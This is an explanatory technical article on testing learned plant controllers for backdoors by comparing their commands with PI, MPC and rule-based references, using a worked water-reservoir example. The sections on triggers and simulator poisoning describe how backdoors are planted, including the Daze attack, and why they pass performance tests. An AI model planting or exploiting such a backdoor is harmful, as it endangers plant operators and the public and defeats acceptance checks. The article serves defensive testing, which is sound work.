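# Testing learned controllers for backdoors by comparing them with classical controllers

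## What is compared, and what the comparison is meant to find

A controller is the part of a plant that reads the sensors and sets what the pumps, valves or compressors do next. Classical controllers follow a formula or written rule that an engineer can check. A learned controller, also called a policy, is a neural network, usually trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, which means trial and error towards a numerical reward. Its rule is spread over thousands of weights, and anyone involved in the training can hide a backdoor there, which is behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. One way to look for a backdoor is to give the learned controller and a trusted classical controller the same plant states and examine the states where their commands differ widely. Such a state may contain a trigger, or it may equally be one where the learned controller performs better than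 the classical one, which is the reason for using it. Most of the effort in the test goes into distinguishing these two cases.

### The loop and the example plant

The plant is the physical equipment, and its state is its levels, flows, pressures and temperatures at a given moment. Sensors measure the state, the controller computes a command from the readings, and actuators such as pumps and valves carry out the command. This changes the state, which the sensors then measure again. *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018) treats the plant and controller together as one closed-loop system with no outside inputs, so the starting state determines everything that follows. Real plants are also affected by weather and customer demand, but feedback matters just as much in them. A bad command changes the state from which the controller computes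 its next command, and the harm can build up from step to step.

The example from here on is a small water reservoir with one pump. The numbers are fictitious and serve only as illustration.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Floor area | 400 m² |
| Depth | 5 m |
| Minimum permitted level | 1 m |
| Pump command *u* | 0 (off) to 1 (full) |
| Pump flow | 0.10*u* m³ per second |
| Pump power | 100*u* kW |
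| Price of power | 0.24 per kWh at peak, 0.08 off-peak |
| Reference controller | PI, setpoint 3.5 m, gain 0.4 per metre |
| Learned controller | a neural network trained to cut the power bill |

Write *h* for the level in metres and *q* for the demand in cubic metres per second. The level then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \frac{0.10\,u - q}{400}$$

When demand is steady at 0.05 m³ per second, the level rises by 0.45 m an hour with the pump at full command and falls at the same rate with the pump stopped. An hour of full pumping costs 24 at peak and 8 off-peak, so a controller saves 16 for each hour of full pumping it moves from peak to off-peak.

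### The controllers

A PID controller works from the error *e*, the gap between the level that the operators want (the setpoint) and the level that the sensor reads. Its command is a weighted sum of the present error, the error accumulated so far and the error's rate of change:

$$u = K_p\,e + K_i \int e\,dt + K_d\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

A PI controller leaves out the last term. For the reservoir, this gives *u* = 0.4(3.5 − *h*) + *I*, limited to the range 0 to 1, where *I* is the accumulated part. At the setpoint the error is zero, but the pump must still replace the water that customers draw, so under the steady demand *I* settles at 0.5. The controller then commands 0.7 at a level of 3.0 m, 0.3 at 4.0 m, and full pumping at 2.25 m or below. The formula does not include the price of power.

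Model-predictive control (MPC) does take account of prices, if the engineer puts them in. At every step the controller uses a model of the plant to forecast the next *N* steps, picks the sequence of commands with the lowest total cost, applies the first command in the sequence and starts again. For the reservoir, with a price *p* in each step and steps Δ*t* hours long, a simple version is

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} 100\,p_k\,u_k\,\Delta t \quad \text{subject to} \quad 1 \le h_k \le 5, \;\; 0 \le u_k \le 1$$

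*Modelling Controllers for Cyber Physical Systems Using Neural Networks* (Vijayasri Mohan Kumar, 2022) describes model predictive control (MPC) as effective but slow and computationally intensive, and studies neural networks as faster imitations of it.

An operator rule is simpler than either. Plant staff might run the reservoir on this one:

$$u = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h < 2 \\ 0 & \text{if } h > 4.5 \\ \text{its previous value} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

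The learned controller is a function *u* = π(*y*), where *y* is the list of inputs, which here could be the level, the demand, the hour and the current price. Training sets the weights inside π. *AutoRepair* (2023), a paper on repairing faulty neural controllers, distinguishes two usual training methods, reinforcement learning and supervised learning from data the plant has already recorded. A plain feedforward network has no memory, so its command depends only on the present inputs. PID and MPC controllers, as *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* describes them, also have an internal state, such as the accumulated error *I* above. Two PI controllers at the same level can therefore issue different commands if their histories differ, so giving the learned and classical controllers "the same input" takes some care.

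### Backdoors and their triggers

*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and other physical AI systems, defines a policy with a backdoor as one that behaves normally on benign inputs but does what the attacker chose, often something unsafe, when the trigger appears. The trigger region is the set of inputs that cause this behaviour. For example, a backdoor in the reservoir's controller might stop the pump whenever the level is between 2.0 and 2.1 m on a weekday evening, and leave every other command unchanged.

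That trigger consists of ordinary readings. Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, call such triggers "in-distribution" because their values are native to the data on which the policy trains and later runs, and they planted such triggers in agents in three common reinforcement-learning environments. Other triggers are foreign signals that normal operation never produces, such as a patch of pixels in the corner of an image, so the attacker must be able to reach the inputs at the right moment. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) criticizes most experiments for taking this access for granted by using video games or simplified control tasks in which the attacker controls the whole observation, while in a real system an attacker can usually alter only part of it. An in-distribution trigger doesn't require the attacker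 to alter the inputs during operation, since the plant will sooner or later drift into the trigger region by itself.

Younesi, Lucia and Youssef (2026) built a simulated example in *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems*. Their wheeled robot follows waypoints under a neural controller that they trained to copy a classical tracking formula. It copied the formula well, with an accumulated tracking error of 57.84 over the test path, against 54.82 for the formula. They then attached a small second network that multiplies the wheel speeds by a factor. They trained the factor to be 1 everywhere except in a square 20 cm on a side around the charging station, where the attack either halts the robot or speeds it up. Younesi and colleagues added the malicious part after training, whereas the backdoors that concern a plant operator here are introduced during training. But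 the trigger is a good model of what to expect in a plant, because it is a small set of states that the machine visits in normal operation, chosen so that a failure there looks like an accident.

### A backdoor planted through the simulator

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a malicious simulator is enough to plant a backdoor in a policy trained in-house, even without an intruder in the training code. Many simulators only receive an action and return the next state, while the user's own code computes the reward. The supplier of such a simulator can neither see nor change the rewards, which rules out earlier attacks that relied on tampering with them.

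The Daze attack changes how the simulator responds. In a small share of training steps, the simulator shows the agent the trigger. If the agent then takes the attacker's target action, training continues normally. If it takes any other action, the simulator temporarily stops carrying out the agent's commands faithfully, so the task goes badly and the user's unaltered reward calculation returns a low score. The training algorithm, working correctly, reinforces the actions that earn more reward, so the agent learns to take the target action whenever the trigger appears.

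Rathbun and colleagues tested Daze on three tasks in MuJoCo, a standard physics simulator for robotics research. The target action was −1 on every actuator, which makes the simulated robot fall over or stop. They counted the attack as successful when every component of the agent's action was within 0.2 of the target.

| Task | Triggered states with target action | Ordinary return, Daze | Ordinary return, no attack |
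|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% | 1,627.8 | 1,736.3 |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 2,321.5 | 2,085.4 |
| Reacher | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |

The return is the total reward over a run without the trigger, averaged over five training runs for each task. On Half Cheetah, the poisoned agents scored 6 per cent lower than the clean ones, a gap of roughly one standard deviation. On the other two tasks, they scored slightly higher. A buyer who saw only these returns would have had no reason to reject any of the poisoned agents.

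The trigger in these experiments was an artificial flag, an extra number appended to the agent's inputs. The figures therefore measure how reliably training implants a rule, but give little evidence of how well a rule could be hidden among the states of a working plant. The attack also works outside the simulator. Rathbun and colleagues put poisoned policies on two real robots with depth cameras and used a plus sign cut from foam as the trigger. One of the two robots drove into another robot at a mock intersection, and the second spun into a wall while carrying a ball on a plate.

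They also point out that existing defences against backdoors assume clean training data as a baseline, and a user whose simulator is malicious has none. This is a reason to use a classical controller as the reference, since an engineer can write a PI formula from the pump's data sheet and the reservoir's dimensions without running the suspect simulator.

### Why an ordinary performance test misses it

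The usual acceptance test runs the policy for a long simulated period and adds up the cost. This test cannot detect a backdoor with a foreign trigger, because the trigger never occurs during the test. Rathbun and colleagues prove a stronger result for Daze. Under the mild assumption that acting at random is never the best strategy, a policy that is optimal in the malicious simulator is also optimal in the honest one. The backdoor therefore doesn't reduce ordinary performance, so a performance test can't detect it.

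The proof relies on triggered inputs that never coincide with ordinary ones. With an in-distribution trigger the policy must act badly in some states that the plant really visits, so its average performance has to drop a little. The reservoir gives an idea of how little. Suppose that the trigger region covers one in 100,000 of the states that the reservoir passes through. A year's trial with a decision every 15 minutes contains 35,040 decisions. If the visits were independent, the chance that the trial never enters the region would be

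$$(1 - 0.00001)^{35{,}040} \approx 0.70$$

The level moves slowly, so in practice the visits come in clusters, and that makes a complete miss more likely still.

Suppose that the trial does enter the trigger region, and the backdoor stops the pump for two hours at peak instead of running it at full command. The controller makes up the missing 200 kWh of pumping off-peak, which lowers the bill by 32. The pump uses about 438,000 kWh over the year, at a cost of at least 35,000, so the total falls by less than 0.1%, which counts as an improvement. A test that also checks the level against the 1 m minimum could catch the stop, but only in a run that enters the trigger region when the level is so low that two hours without pumping would take it below the minimum.

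### Differential testing and the missing oracle

A more direct approach is to check whether each command is right. For that the tester needs a way to know the right command, an old difficulty in software called the oracle problem. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test. Computers can generate millions of test inputs, but without an oracle a person has to work out what each output should have been.

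McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, avoids much of this problem by using a second program for comparison. At the computer maker DIGITAL, he worked on testing C compilers, which translate C source code into machine instructions. He generated random C programs, gave each one to several compilers, and compared the results. If one compiler's result differed from the others, he had found a possible bug without needing to know the right answer in advance. For example, one compiler treated the condition in `if (1.1)` as false, although any non-zero number counts as true in C. The method found new bugs every day. Most were in the comparison compilers, which shows that a program used as a reference can itself be wrong.

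McKeeman also had to allow for differences between correct compilers, which can treat the same construct differently where the C Standard leaves it open. So whenever two results differed, he regenerated the test program with checks on its arithmetic and discarded the test if the program broke the standard. He printed decimal numbers to only a few digits because he was not interested in rounding differences. Comparing controllers also calls for tolerating small differences and looking for legitimate reasons for large ones.

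The method does not carry over fully from compilers to controllers, because two controllers can both be correct and still disagree. Two compilers should agree on a valid program, since the standard fixes the result. No document specifies the one correct pump command at a level of 2 m, and the learned controller is trained to keep the power bill low, which is not part of the PI formula. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021) calls the decision logic of AI controllers "quite different" from that of traditional ones, and this is as true of sound controllers as of poisoned ones. McKeeman could investigate each difference because usable compilers rarely differ. Barr and colleagues call an oracle complete if it accepts every correct behaviour. The rule "accept the learned controller's command if it is close to the PI's" is far from complete, because it rejects the power-saving behaviour that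 the operator paid for.

Suppose the reservoir is at 2.0 m during peak hours, with demand at 0.05 m³ per second as before. The PI controller commands full pumping and the learned controller commands none, a difference of the pump's whole range. If the off-peak price begins in an hour, the level falls to 1.55 m by then, the pump refills the reservoir on cheap power, and the operator saves up to 16. If the peak lasts three more hours and the learned controller keeps the pump off throughout, the level reaches the 1 m minimum after about two and a quarter hours. The level and both commands are the same in the two cases at the moment of comparison, so the gap between the commands is also the same.

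## Choosing and preparing the reference controller

The gap in that last example depends on the reference controller as well as the learned one. Suppose the reservoir is at 3.0 m, demand is 0.05 m³ per second, and two hours of peak price remain before eight hours of cheap power.

| Reference | Pump command | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| PI, accumulated part at 0.5 | 0.7 | the level is 0.5 m below the setpoint |
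| MPC, 24-hour forecast | 0 | without pumping, the level only falls to 2.1 m before cheap power starts |
| Operator rule, pump was off | 0 | between 2 and 4.5 m the rule repeats the previous command |
| Operator rule, pump was on | 1 | same rule, different past |

If a learned controller stops the pump here, its output differs from the PI controller's by 70% of the pump's range but matches the MPC's.

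### What each kind of reference offers

A PI controller is the easiest reference to trust, because an engineer can check each command by hand. Many plants already have one with tuned gains. *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design* (Sarhadi, 2025) reports that PID and MPC remain the most widely used controllers in industry. The drawback of a PI controller is that its formula leaves out relevant information, which for the reservoir includes forecasts, the 1 m minimum and the price.

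Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, ran a PI controller, an MPC and several learned controllers on the same simulated house in Brussels, with underfloor heating from a heat pump. The permitted temperature band is narrow while the family is at home and wide otherwise. The PI controller received no forecast of the band, so it did not heat in advance. Over the test periods it accumulated 59.1 kelvin-hours outside the band (one kelvin-hour is one degree for one hour), and 29.3 of them fell within two hours of a switch between the bands. A learned controller that preheats the house will therefore regularly diverge from the PI controller before the family comes home, and a tester can predict these divergences because the PI formula does not use a forecast.

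MPC removes many of them, because the engineer can give it the learned controller's own objective. In the Brussels house, that objective was energy plus a weight times the time and distance outside the band. At the largest weight tried for all three methods, the MPC used 2.16 kWh per square metre and the learned controllers from two training algorithms used 2.11 and 2.13, against 2.50 for the PI controller. The weight affected energy use more than the method did. An MPC with a near-absolute comfort limit used 6.8 per cent more energy than the same MPC at the largest ordinary weight, and the corresponding difference for the learned controllers was about 30 per cent. So a reference MPC whose weight differs from the one in the learned controller's reward will diverge from that controller even without a backdoor. The tester therefore needs the exact reward function, which an operator who trained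 the policy in-house will have.

Equal objectives still don't guarantee equal commands. At that weight, the learned controllers spent about twice as many kelvin-hours outside the band as the MPC. At some low weights, only the learned controllers ever switched the heating on. Liebeskind and colleagues point out that their MPC assigns no value to what happens after its 24-hour forecast. The reservoir's MPC has the same weakness. It assigns no value to water left in the tank at the end of the forecast, so it plans to finish at 1 m. Crediting each remaining metre with its off-peak replacement cost, about 9, largely fixes this.

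There are also states in which MPC has no solution. Suppose that the reservoir is at 1.1 m and demand is 0.12 m³ per second, which is more than the pump can deliver. Even at full pumping the level falls by 0.18 m an hour and passes the minimum after 33 minutes. No sequence of commands meets the constraints, so the solver returns nothing, in just the kind of state where a tester most wants a reference command. The usual remedy is a slack variable *s*, which lets the level go below the minimum at a price ρ:

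$$\min_{u,\,s} \; \sum_{k} \left(100\,p_k\,u_k\,\Delta t + \rho\, s_k\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h_k \ge 1 - s_k, \;\; s_k \ge 0$$

The penalty ρ has to be higher than the cost of the pumping that would prevent a shortfall. Raising the level by 1 m takes 111 kWh, which costs about 27 at peak, so a ρ above 27 per metre in each step is enough. The solution then matches the strict one whenever a strict one exists. If ρ is only 10 and the forecast ends during the peak, the MPC may plan to break the limit in the last step because the penalty is less than the cost of pumping.

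In other states MPC has more than one optimal solution. With the reservoir again at 2.0 m and three peak hours left, the pump has to run for about 23 minutes at full power to keep the level above 1 m until the cheap period. Power costs the same throughout the peak, so the bill is the same whether the pump runs now or in two hours. Every first command from 0 to 1 is therefore optimal, and the one that the solver returns depends on its algorithm. The engineer can break the tie by adding a tiny penalty on late pumping, or record the whole range of optimal first commands and measure the learned controller's distance from that range.

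Computing time also matters. The MPC for the Brussels house needed 4.0 seconds per command on average, and the networks needed 22 millionths of a second. For 100,000 plant states, the MPC would need more than four and a half days on one processor core, and the networks about two seconds. The solver also had a time limit, which made its results vary slightly from run to run. Stopping the solver at a fixed accuracy is better for a comparison, because the same state then gives the same command each time.

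MPC's main drawback is that it needs a plant model. In *A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks*, Ürkmez, Kallesøe and colleagues (2025) name model uncertainty and demand forecast errors as the main difficulties in scheduling pumps. They assume that these errors stay within known bounds, and their MPC plans pumping that meets the constraints for any error within those bounds. On a model of the network in Randers, Denmark, it kept to the constraints better than an ordinary MPC at a comparable cost. A more cautious MPC will tend to hold more water in reserve, so the reference command also depends on how cautious the MPC is set to be.

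Operator rules describe what plant staff do in practice. According to the *Comprehensive Review on the Control of Heat Pumps for Energy Flexibility* (2025), they can use measurements alone or also include prices, but they do not aim for an optimum. They can be very crude. The rule-based baseline in *WaterAdmin* (2026) switches pumps on and off based only on whether demand exceeds the available supply. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a set of test problems for reinforcement learning, includes a water network whose default rule starts a pump when its tank level is below 5.0, stops it above 8.0, and otherwise leaves it as it is.

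A rule that only switches a pump on or off is a poor reference for a controller with a continuous command. At steady demand, the reservoir's rule runs the pump for about five and a half hours and then turns it off for as long. A learned controller that holds the pump at 0.5 moves the same amount of water, yet it differs from the rule by half the pump's range at every moment. The rule is more useful at extreme water levels. Below 2 m it always commands full pumping, so a learned controller that stops the pump there needs a good explanation.

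### Giving both controllers the same inputs

Many large divergences in a first attempt are likely to come from set-up mistakes. In the Brussels house, each network produces a number between −1 and 1, which the software converts into a heating command between 0 and 1. A raw output of 0 therefore means half power, and a tester who overlooks the conversion will find a divergence of 0.5 when both controllers are commanding half power. Comparing a level in metres with one expressed as a percentage of depth causes the same kind of error.

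The reference controller also needs the right limits and timing. At 2.05 m the PI formula gives 1.08, which the tester has to cut to 1, as the pump would, before taking the difference. If the PI software adds up its error every minute in the plant but only every 15 minutes in the comparison, with the same constants, the accumulated part grows 15 times too slowly. Setpoints must match current practice too. Liebeskind and colleagues replaced the PI controller's usual setpoint with one that followed the same changing temperature band as the other controllers, so that they all worked towards the same target.

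Both controllers should receive the sensor's reading, including its errors. Sarhadi lists noise, bias, drift and limited resolution among the errors of real sensors. In a simulation, it is easy to accidentally give the reference the true level instead. If the sensor reads 0.1 m too low, this mistake alone shifts the PI command by 0.04.

Forecasts are harder to equalise. The learned controllers in the Brussels house had 27 inputs, including the time, the previous command, and forecasts of the weather and the temperature band at five points up to 12 hours ahead. The MPC received exact forecasts for each of its 96 steps, including forecasts of the heat given off by people and appliances, which the networks did not receive. This extra information must account for some of the difference between their commands. For the reservoir, the tester should store the demand forecast the operator had at the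 time and give it to the MPC. With a perfect forecast, the MPC would fill the tank before a surge in demand that nobody could have predicted, and the learned controller would look wrong for not doing the same.

The reference doesn't have to use every input of the learned controller. The PI formula uses only the level, so a trigger hidden in the price or the hour changes the learned command but not the reference command. This advantage of simple references is easy to overlook because their economic performance is poor. An MPC that uses the price will also respond to an odd price, and its command may partly follow the learned controller's.

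### The reference controller's memory

To see how much a PI controller's history can change its command, suppose the accumulated part *I* starts at 0.5, grows by 0.1 per hour for each metre of error, and stays between 0 and 1. At 3.0 m the command is 0.2 + *I*, limited to 1.

| How the tester sets *I* | *I* | Command at 3.0 m |
|---|---|---|
| Steady-state value for the present demand | 0.5 | 0.7 |
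| Replay: level fell from 4.8 m over four hours | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Replay: level rose from 1.2 m over four hours | 1 | 1 |
| Sweep over all values | 0 to 1 | 0.2 to 1 |

The two replays differ by almost half the pump's range at the same level and demand, and the learned controller causes none of that difference.

Replaying a history means feeding the PI controller the readings that led up to the state. This can mislead when the learned controller was running the pump, even though it looks like the most realistic method. The PI controller's commands then had no effect on the level, so its error kept accumulating however much pumping it called for. Control engineers call this windup. In the second replay, *I* would have reached 1.06 without its cap, but if the PI controller had been running the pump, *I* could have had a quite different value when the level reached 3.0 m. A standard fix is to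 reset *I* at every step so that the formula reproduces the command the pump actually received. This works well when an operator switches from one controller to another, but it spoils the comparison because the reference then follows the learned controller. A backdoor that stops the pump for two hours would produce one large divergence at the start and small ones after that.

With the steady-state value, *I* is whatever pumping would balance the present demand, which is 10*q* for this reservoir. The command becomes

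$$u = 0.4\,(3.5 - h) + 10\,q$$

again limited to the range 0 to 1. It now depends only on the level and the demand, so the tester can compute it for any state without inventing a past. It is slightly artificial, since a working plant is rarely steady.

The sweep uses every possible *I* and measures how far the learned command is from the nearest PI command. Any distance that remains cannot be due to the PI controller's memory. But at 3.0 m the PI commands in the sweep cover four fifths of the pump's range, so a backdoor that commands 0.3 there would show no divergence. Limiting the sweep to the values of *I* in the plant's records helps. If those run from 0.4 to 0.6, the PI commands run from 0.6 to 0.8, and the same backdoor is 0.3 away from the nearest one. A sensible order is to screen all states with the steady-state value, then use the restricted sweep on the states that stand out to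 see whether the divergence remains. The restricted sweep should also cover a sample of the other states, because the steady-state value can hide a divergence as well as create one.

The other references also depend on past values. The operator rule needs its previous command, so in the middle band the tester should compute both versions. The MPC for the Brussels house plans with five temperatures, including those of the walls and the floor, and a filter estimates the unmeasured ones from past readings. For an isolated state, the tester has to supply these estimates, and poor ones will produce poor commands. If the learned controller takes its own previous command as an input, as the networks in that house did, the tester also has to supply a plausible value for it.

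### Keeping the reference independent

The comparison can only reveal faults that the two controllers do not share. Liebeskind and colleagues fitted the MPC's model to two weeks of data from the same simulator they later tested it on, and they list this among the study's limitations. This does little harm in a study of comfort and energy, but it could cause the comparison to miss a backdoor, because the backdoor may have come from the simulator.

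Suppose someone has altered the reservoir's simulator so that the pump delivers no water between 2.0 and 2.1 m on weekday evenings. A policy trained in this simulator learns to stop the pump under those conditions, since running it costs money and achieves nothing. If an engineer fits a detailed model to data from the same simulator, the model will include the same dead region, and an MPC that uses it will also stop the pump, so the divergence is zero. The PI formula, with gains from the real plant, commands full pumping, so the divergence is 1.

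The attack by Rathbun and colleagues is less crude but poses a similar risk. If the agent ignores the trigger, their simulator replaces its command with a random one for a time. A flexible model fitted to such data could learn that only the attacker's target command gives good results near the trigger, and an MPC using that model might then choose the command by itself. A model with only two unknowns, the floor area and the pump's flow, cannot represent such a local rule, so the false data would only shift both estimates a little. That is a good reason to prefer a simple model even where a flexible one predicts better on average.

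A controller is not necessarily independent just because it is called "MPC". *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes the boundary between MPC and model-based reinforcement learning as blurry, since many versions of both learn their models from data. Gnu-RL, one of the systems it reviews, is an MPC that first learns by imitation and then adapts through reinforcement learning. Such a controller should not serve as a reference unless the operator knows where all of its training data came from.

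Imitation can also be reversed, by training a network to copy the MPC. Clavière, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Trajectory Tracking Control for Robotic Vehicles Using Counterexample Guided Training*, trained small networks to steer simulated cars and quadcopters. They computed the MPC's commands for a set of states and fitted a network to them. A search program then looked for starting points from which the network would steer the vehicle out of a safe corridor around the planned path. They added the MPC's commands for those failures to the training data and repeated the process. In 44 of 50 cases, the search eventually found no more failures.

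For a clean policy of this kind, the teacher is a very sensitive reference. The network was supposed to copy it, so the tester cannot explain a large divergence as a better strategy. But the network also copies the teacher's mistakes. If the MPC's model has the dead region described above, both controllers stop the pump and the comparison shows no divergence. The tester then needs another reference that was not used in training, even if it matches the network less closely.

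Everything that determines the reference command should therefore come from outside the suspect simulator. For the reservoir, the sources are the construction drawings, the pump's data sheet, the demand meters and the PI gains in the plant's settings. A site test can confirm the model. With the pump stopped and demand at 0.05 m³ per second, the level should fall by 0.45 m in an hour. Independent sources are harder to find for larger networks. Ürkmez and colleagues derived their error bounds partly from a simulation of the water network, and a utility that did the same for a reference would have to check that the simulation came from a different source than the one used in training. The suspect simulator can still help suggest states at which to compare the controllers.

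### Several references at once

Every reference controller has gaps, so a tester might use three and take the majority output. Software engineers tried this idea long ago as N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the majority result is used. The promised reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked program. Six programs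 never failed, and the worst failed on about 1 per cent of inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, and in two of those cases eight programs failed together. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that 127 shared failures would have been expected if the programs had failed independently.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a line, missed one of the two possible cases. Knight and Leveson found no ambiguity in the specification that would explain these faults, and suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

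Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had measured a "casual programming process", and that better development rules would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' own published experiments. They also cited a NASA-led study that one of the critics had worked on. Its 20 programs were developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended, and it also rejected independence. The reply is convincing on the narrow question of independence. Knight and Leveson had never claimed that several versions are useless, and they had limited their result to the program they studied.

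Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, suggests that program may be close to a worst case because it combines many conditions with a logical "or". A wrong value in one condition has no effect unless all the others are false, so unrelated errors in different programs tend to affect the output on the same inputs. Bishop also notes that maximum and minimum functions hide errors in the same way. Every controller has these functions in its actuator limits. At 1.5 m the PI formula gives 1.3, which the limit cuts to 1, and the command would still be 1 if the gain were a third too low. The same limit can hide an error in the MPC's model. Faults in both references will therefore tend to appear in the same middle range of states.

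Voting can still help when failures are correlated. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. Of the 69 programs they asked for, 48 passed the acceptance test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, when 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Writing the programs in different languages did not remove these shared failures. Majority votes among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

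Voting works less well for controllers, because sound ones often disagree. At 3.0 m, with two hours of peak left and the pump already running, the PI controller and the operator rule would outvote the MPC. A learned controller that stops the pump would then fail the test, even though stopping it is the cheapest safe command. The PI formula and the rule both leave out the price, so their two votes reflect the same omission. The references may also share a faulty level sensor or a wrong figure for the floor area, and then even a unanimous vote is weak evidence.

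The tester should keep the divergence from each reference separate. If the learned command is far from the PI controller's but close to the MPC's, the price is the likely reason. If it is far from both, the state deserves a closer look. The tester can investigate every state where at least one reference diverges, or only those where all of them do. Requiring all of them to diverge saves a lot of work but misses any backdoor whose command is close to that of even one reference. Suppose each of two references fails to expose one backdoor in ten. If they miss backdoors independently, a tester who investigates every divergence from either one will miss one in a hundred. If they miss the same backdoors, the second reference doesn't help, and the tester will still miss one in ten.

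## Measuring divergence and finding out how much of it is normal

Once both controllers receive the same inputs, the tester needs to measure how much their commands differ. Here are two states of the reservoir, both at peak price.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 3.0 m | 4.7 m |
| Demand | 0.05 m³ per second | 0.02 m³ per second |
| Accumulated part *I* of the PI controller | 0.5 | 0.2 |
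| PI command | 0.7 | 0 (the formula gives −0.28) |
| Learned command | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Divergence | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The divergence is half the pump's range in both states, so the tester cannot use its size to decide which state to examine first. But at state A the learned controller delays pumping when power is at its peak price, while at state B it buys power at that price to pump water into a nearly full tank.

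### The distance between two commands

For actuator *i*, let the learned command be $u_i^L$ and the reference command $u_i^R$. The one-step distance is the gap between them as a share of the actuator's range:

$$d_i = \frac{|u_i^L - u_i^R|}{u_i^{\max} - u_i^{\min}}$$

Dividing each gap by the equipment's range puts different equipment on one scale. A gap of 9 degrees on a valve that turns through 90 degrees and a gap of 150 revolutions per minute on a pump that runs at up to 1,500 both count as 0.1.

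A plant with *m* actuators also needs a combined figure. Two common choices are the largest distance and the root mean square:

$$D_{\max} = \max_i d_i \qquad\qquad D_{\mathrm{rms}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i^2}$$

Suppose a backdoor in an eight-pump station stops one pump that should be running at full speed, while the other seven commands match the reference. The largest distance is 1, the root mean square is 0.35 and the plain average is 0.125. If all eight commands instead differ by 0.2, which is probably harmless, all three measures are 0.2. The plain average is therefore higher for these small differences than for the stopped pump. The largest distance always shows when a single actuator differs a lot, but in a big station some actuator nearly always does, so the tester should keep the individual distances too.

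Interchangeable equipment causes false alarms. If one controller runs pump 1 and the other runs pump 2, the distance is 1 on both pumps, although the station delivers the same amount of water. Comparing total flow avoids these false alarms but would also hide a backdoor that wears out one pump by running it day and night.

For the reservoir, the signed difference δ = *u*ᴸ − *u*ᴿ is −0.5 at state A and +0.5 at state B, so the learned controller pumps less than the PI controller at A and more at B. The sign is useful because a network trained to cut the power bill should rarely pump more than the PI controller at peak price, so a positive δ at that price is a first clue.

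The two divergences also depend on the PI controller's memory to different degrees. At state A, an *I* of 0.4 instead of 0.5 would reduce the divergence to 0.4. At state B, *I* could be as high as 0.48 and the PI command would still be 0.

One-step distance works well for detecting a backdoor that issues a drastic command, even a brief one, if the tester compares the controllers at a triggered state. It is poor at detecting a small persistent bias, because a command that is always 0.03 too low is hidden by ordinary differences ten times as large.

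### Direction, gain and trajectories

Two commands can be close together and still push the plant in opposite directions. In the reservoir, a command of 10*q* replaces exactly the water that customers draw, so a higher command raises the level and a lower one reduces it. The controllers disagree in sign when

$$(u^L - 10q)\,(u^R - 10q) < 0$$

This happens at both A and B, so sign disagreement does not rank those two states. It is useful for detecting a backdoor that reverses the controller's reaction near the setpoint, so that the pump speeds up when the level is too high. At a level of 3.55 m, which is 5 cm above the setpoint, and a demand of 0.05, the PI controller commands 0.48 and the reversed controller 0.52. The commands differ by only 0.04, but under the reversed controller the 5 cm error grows to a metre in a little over eight hours.

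The local gain measures this reaction directly. It is the change in the command for a small change in one input, and the tester compares the two gains at the same state:

$$G = \left|\frac{\partial u^L}{\partial h} - \frac{\partial u^R}{\partial h}\right|$$

The PI controller's gain is −0.4 per metre while the pump is within its limits, and the reversed controller's is +0.4, so *G* is 0.8. A large gain can also mark the edge of a trigger region. If the command falls from 1 to 0 within a centimetre of level, the gain there is −100 per metre. Inside the region the command is flat and the gain is zero, as it is for a PI controller at its upper limit. A tester who measures only gains could therefore sample the middle of a trigger region and miss it. Controllers without backdoors can have sharp edges too, for example at the level where a price-saving network starts the pump.

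Learned controllers without a planted backdoor can also have much higher gains than classical ones. The gain margin is the factor by which an engineer could multiply the whole loop's gain before the loop becomes unstable, and Sarhadi gives a factor of 2 (6 decibels) as a typical minimum. Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani measured this margin in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025), using a standard test problem with two masses joined by a spring. The classical controller had a margin of 21.15 decibels, a factor of about 11. The four learned controllers had margins between 1.43 and 2.85 decibels, factors of about 1.2 to 1.4. Nobody had planted a backdoor in them, and all four still brought the masses to the target.

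To see how small differences add up, the tester can start both controllers from the same state, simulate each for a time *T*, and compare the levels:

$$R = \max_{0 \le t \le T} |h^L(t) - h^R(t)|$$

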